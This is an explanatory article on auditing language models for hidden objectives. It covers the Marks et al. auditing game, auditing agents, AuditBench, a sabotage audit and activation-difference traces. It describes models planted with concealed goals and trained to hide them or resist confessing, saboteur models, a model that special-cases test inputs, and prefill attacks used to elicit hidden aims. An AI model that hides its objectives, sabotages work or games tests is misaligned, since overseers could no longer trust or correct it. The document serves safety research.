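Marks and colleagues later repeated Team 1's search without the audited model. They used semantic search, which turns texts into lists of numbers to find texts with similar meanings. When they searched with Team 1's sentence, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The autoencoder feature may therefore have been active simply because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly, so Team 1's result doesn't show that the autoencoder revealed something hidden in the model.

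Autoencoders did better when the auditor began with an example of the behaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the study, describes an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching the data for such a recipe returns only recipes, but the features active while the model writes it include some about reward-model biases. Two such features were also active on more than 90% of the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, even in ordinary conversations. This is better evidence that the model connects the biases with its own answers, though the researchers looked at those tokens only after noticing one of the features there.

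The researchers also steered with individual features to see which ones affected the biased text. The sizes of the effects usually made sense, but the signs often did not. For some biases, features that were clearly about reward-model bias had a strong negative effect, as if they suppressed the biased behaviour. The method worked when the researchers ignored the sign and used large interventions, but they chose those settings knowing which features they wanted to find. An auditor who trusted the signs could have reported the opposite of the model's actual objective.

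Methods that used only the model's text were also productive. With one prefilled opening to the model's answer, 11% of answers mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them, even though the model had been trained to resist such attacks. When the researchers had the model continue a plain description of an AI assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations revealed important facts about the biases, but so did 2.4% of the texts it produced from an empty prompt. The invented documents had evidently made the subject unusually easy to elicit.

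All three successful teams won by finding those documents, which stated the supposed biases outright. An ordinary model's training data may not include any document that describes what the model selects for. The game is therefore better evidence of auditors' ability to trace odd behaviour to its source in training data than of their ability to read an objective from activations.

### Replacing the auditors with agents

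Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, reports that an investigating agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

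Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to those successes. But the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so its score may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the audited model, so other groups can try their own methods on it.

One game is also weak evidence about other objectives. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour has four versions, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one model learned to conceal the behaviour by imitating answers that revealed nothing, while the other was also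 penalised for confessing.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
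| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the five tools that used the model's internals did as well as the best text-based ones. Their value also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models that had learned from documents and been taught to conceal by imitation, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models penalised for confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average in any group.

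The tools did help in some individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an autoencoder, whose features led it to AI governance. With two of the helper-assisted text tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. This model was one of 12 the researchers used to develop the tools, so it is a favourable example.

The hardest models to audit were trained on example conversations and penalised for confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the easiest group, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who had tested the tools only on the easiest group would have greatly overestimated how well they work on the hardest.

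### Evidence that the auditor did not use

Sometimes a tool produced the right clue and the agent still failed. One AuditBench model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. The autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

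The agent often used its tools poorly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, it never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway. This explains why the helper models made such a difference. They generated varied prompts, so the agent didn't have to think of them.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They were much better at finding a model that gave in to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but worse at finding one that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60).

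In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found that evidence was lost at a later stage. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work but did not train them to hide it from auditors. An automated agent tested these and two benign models in about 2,100 conversations. Only one saboteur was identifiable from the agent's overall report and average scores. The agent had almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but those findings were lost in the summary among many examples of other erratic behaviour. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours.

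An audit can therefore fail because the tool missed the objective, the auditor misread the tool's output, or someone left the finding out of the summary. Researchers can tell these causes apart by checking each tool's output against the known objective as well as grading the auditor's final report. Sheshadri and colleagues checked tool output this way while developing their tools, and found that good output often failed to improve the agent's results.

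### The planting can leave its own trace

Even when a tool works on a model organism, it may be detecting the way the researchers made the organism. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular set of data. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, averages the change in activations over 10,000 random web texts:

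*δ* = average of (*h*_after − *h*_before)

They calculated *δ* separately for each of the first five tokens of the texts, at the middle layer. When they had the model translate *δ* into words, those words often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding a multiple of *δ* to the activations made the model write text much like its fine-tuning data, whatever the prompt.

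One of the models had learned a preference for cats from data that contained only sequences of numbers. The words obtained from *δ* still included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The researchers then gave these words and steered texts to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. Other agents could only chat:

| Agent | Broad objective identified | Most of the details identified |
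|---|---|---|
| With the activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| With the activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, with 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The advantage on details is about 30-fold, but mainly because the chat-only agents hardly ever succeeded. "Broad objective" also overstates what the agents found. For models trained on false facts about baking, naming the subject was enough to count. That identifies the topic of the training data but not the criterion by which the model selects its outputs. A model trained to warn people against risky investments might well produce "stocks" and "investments" too.

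The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can predict them better by favoring cake-related text in every context. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the component of the activations along *δ* with its value from the original model. The altered models were worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three were better at predicting ordinary web text.

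Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents on one subject weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Model organisms made by narrow fine-tuning may therefore make interpretability tools look more effective than they would be on an ordinary model.

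The mixed-in text also made some models learn the planted facts less well. This was clearest in the smallest Llama model, where the trace had vanished with the first 4,000 mixed-in texts. If a tool fails on such a model, researchers have to check that the planted property is still there before they blame the tool.

### Networks built from a known program

Fine-tuning leaves researchers unsure of what happens inside the network, so some tests start from a known mechanism instead. Tracr, released in 2023, compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what each part does and can check an analyst's account part by part. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so the small transformers in InterpBench, a 2024 collection, are instead trained to make their internal steps match a chosen program. Such networks can test whether a circuit-finding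 method picks out the right parts, but their programs do simple tasks, and nobody can yet write down the program for an objective as general as pleasing reward models.

Knowing the rule that generated a network's training labels is not enough to check an account of how the network works. In a 2023 challenge, Stephen Casper trained two small networks on labels produced by secret rules and invited other researchers to recover the rules from the networks. Two of them did, which was a success for reverse engineering. But a network can learn to produce the right labels by a different method, as the clock and pizza networks did with addition, so an analyst's account of the mechanism may be correct even if it doesn't resemble the rule.

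### What a blind test should report

A test has to include clean models, because otherwise an auditor who accuses every model gets a perfect score. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so its success rates do not measure false alarms. The sabotage test included two benign models. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models, which ranked them correctly but did not clear the benign ones. One benign model had given a false report while acting as a monitor, and someone would have had to investigate that in a real audit.

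Two clean models are also too few to measure a false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flags half of all clean models would still pass both as clean a quarter of the time. The rate matters a great deal if hidden objectives are rare. Suppose 10 of 200 models have one, and a method flags 90% of those and 20% of the others. It flags 9 models correctly and 38 wrongly, so fewer than one in five flagged models has a hidden objective.

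Researchers should count wrong hypotheses even when the auditor also finds the right one. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in 58% of runs, with ten guesses per run. If each successful run contained one correct guess, about 6% of all guesses were correct. Some of the rest may have described real quirks that Llama already had, but a developer who received ten guesses would have to investigate them all. Auditors should therefore say how confident they are in each hypothesis and record the ones they abandoned.

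The test also needs an auditor who works from behaviour alone, with as much time and computing power as the others. Minder and colleagues were stricter, giving their chat-only agents up to ten times as many questions. If auditors can see the training data, the test should also include a search of the data that doesn't use the model. Without this baseline, Marks and colleagues would have drawn a much stronger conclusion about autoencoders.

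Finally, the auditors' instructions shouldn't hint at the answer. Team 1's winning sentence was based on the phrase "potentially concerning" in the rules of the game, and the auditor in the sabotage test knew that he was looking for sabotage. In a harder test, auditors would know only that some of the models may have been altered. The test could include harmless objectives that nobody would think to look for, and pairs of models with opposite objectives, such as promoting risky investments and discouraging them. A tool that detects only the subject of the training would give much the same result for both models in such a pair, so the auditor would need another way to tell which objective each model has.
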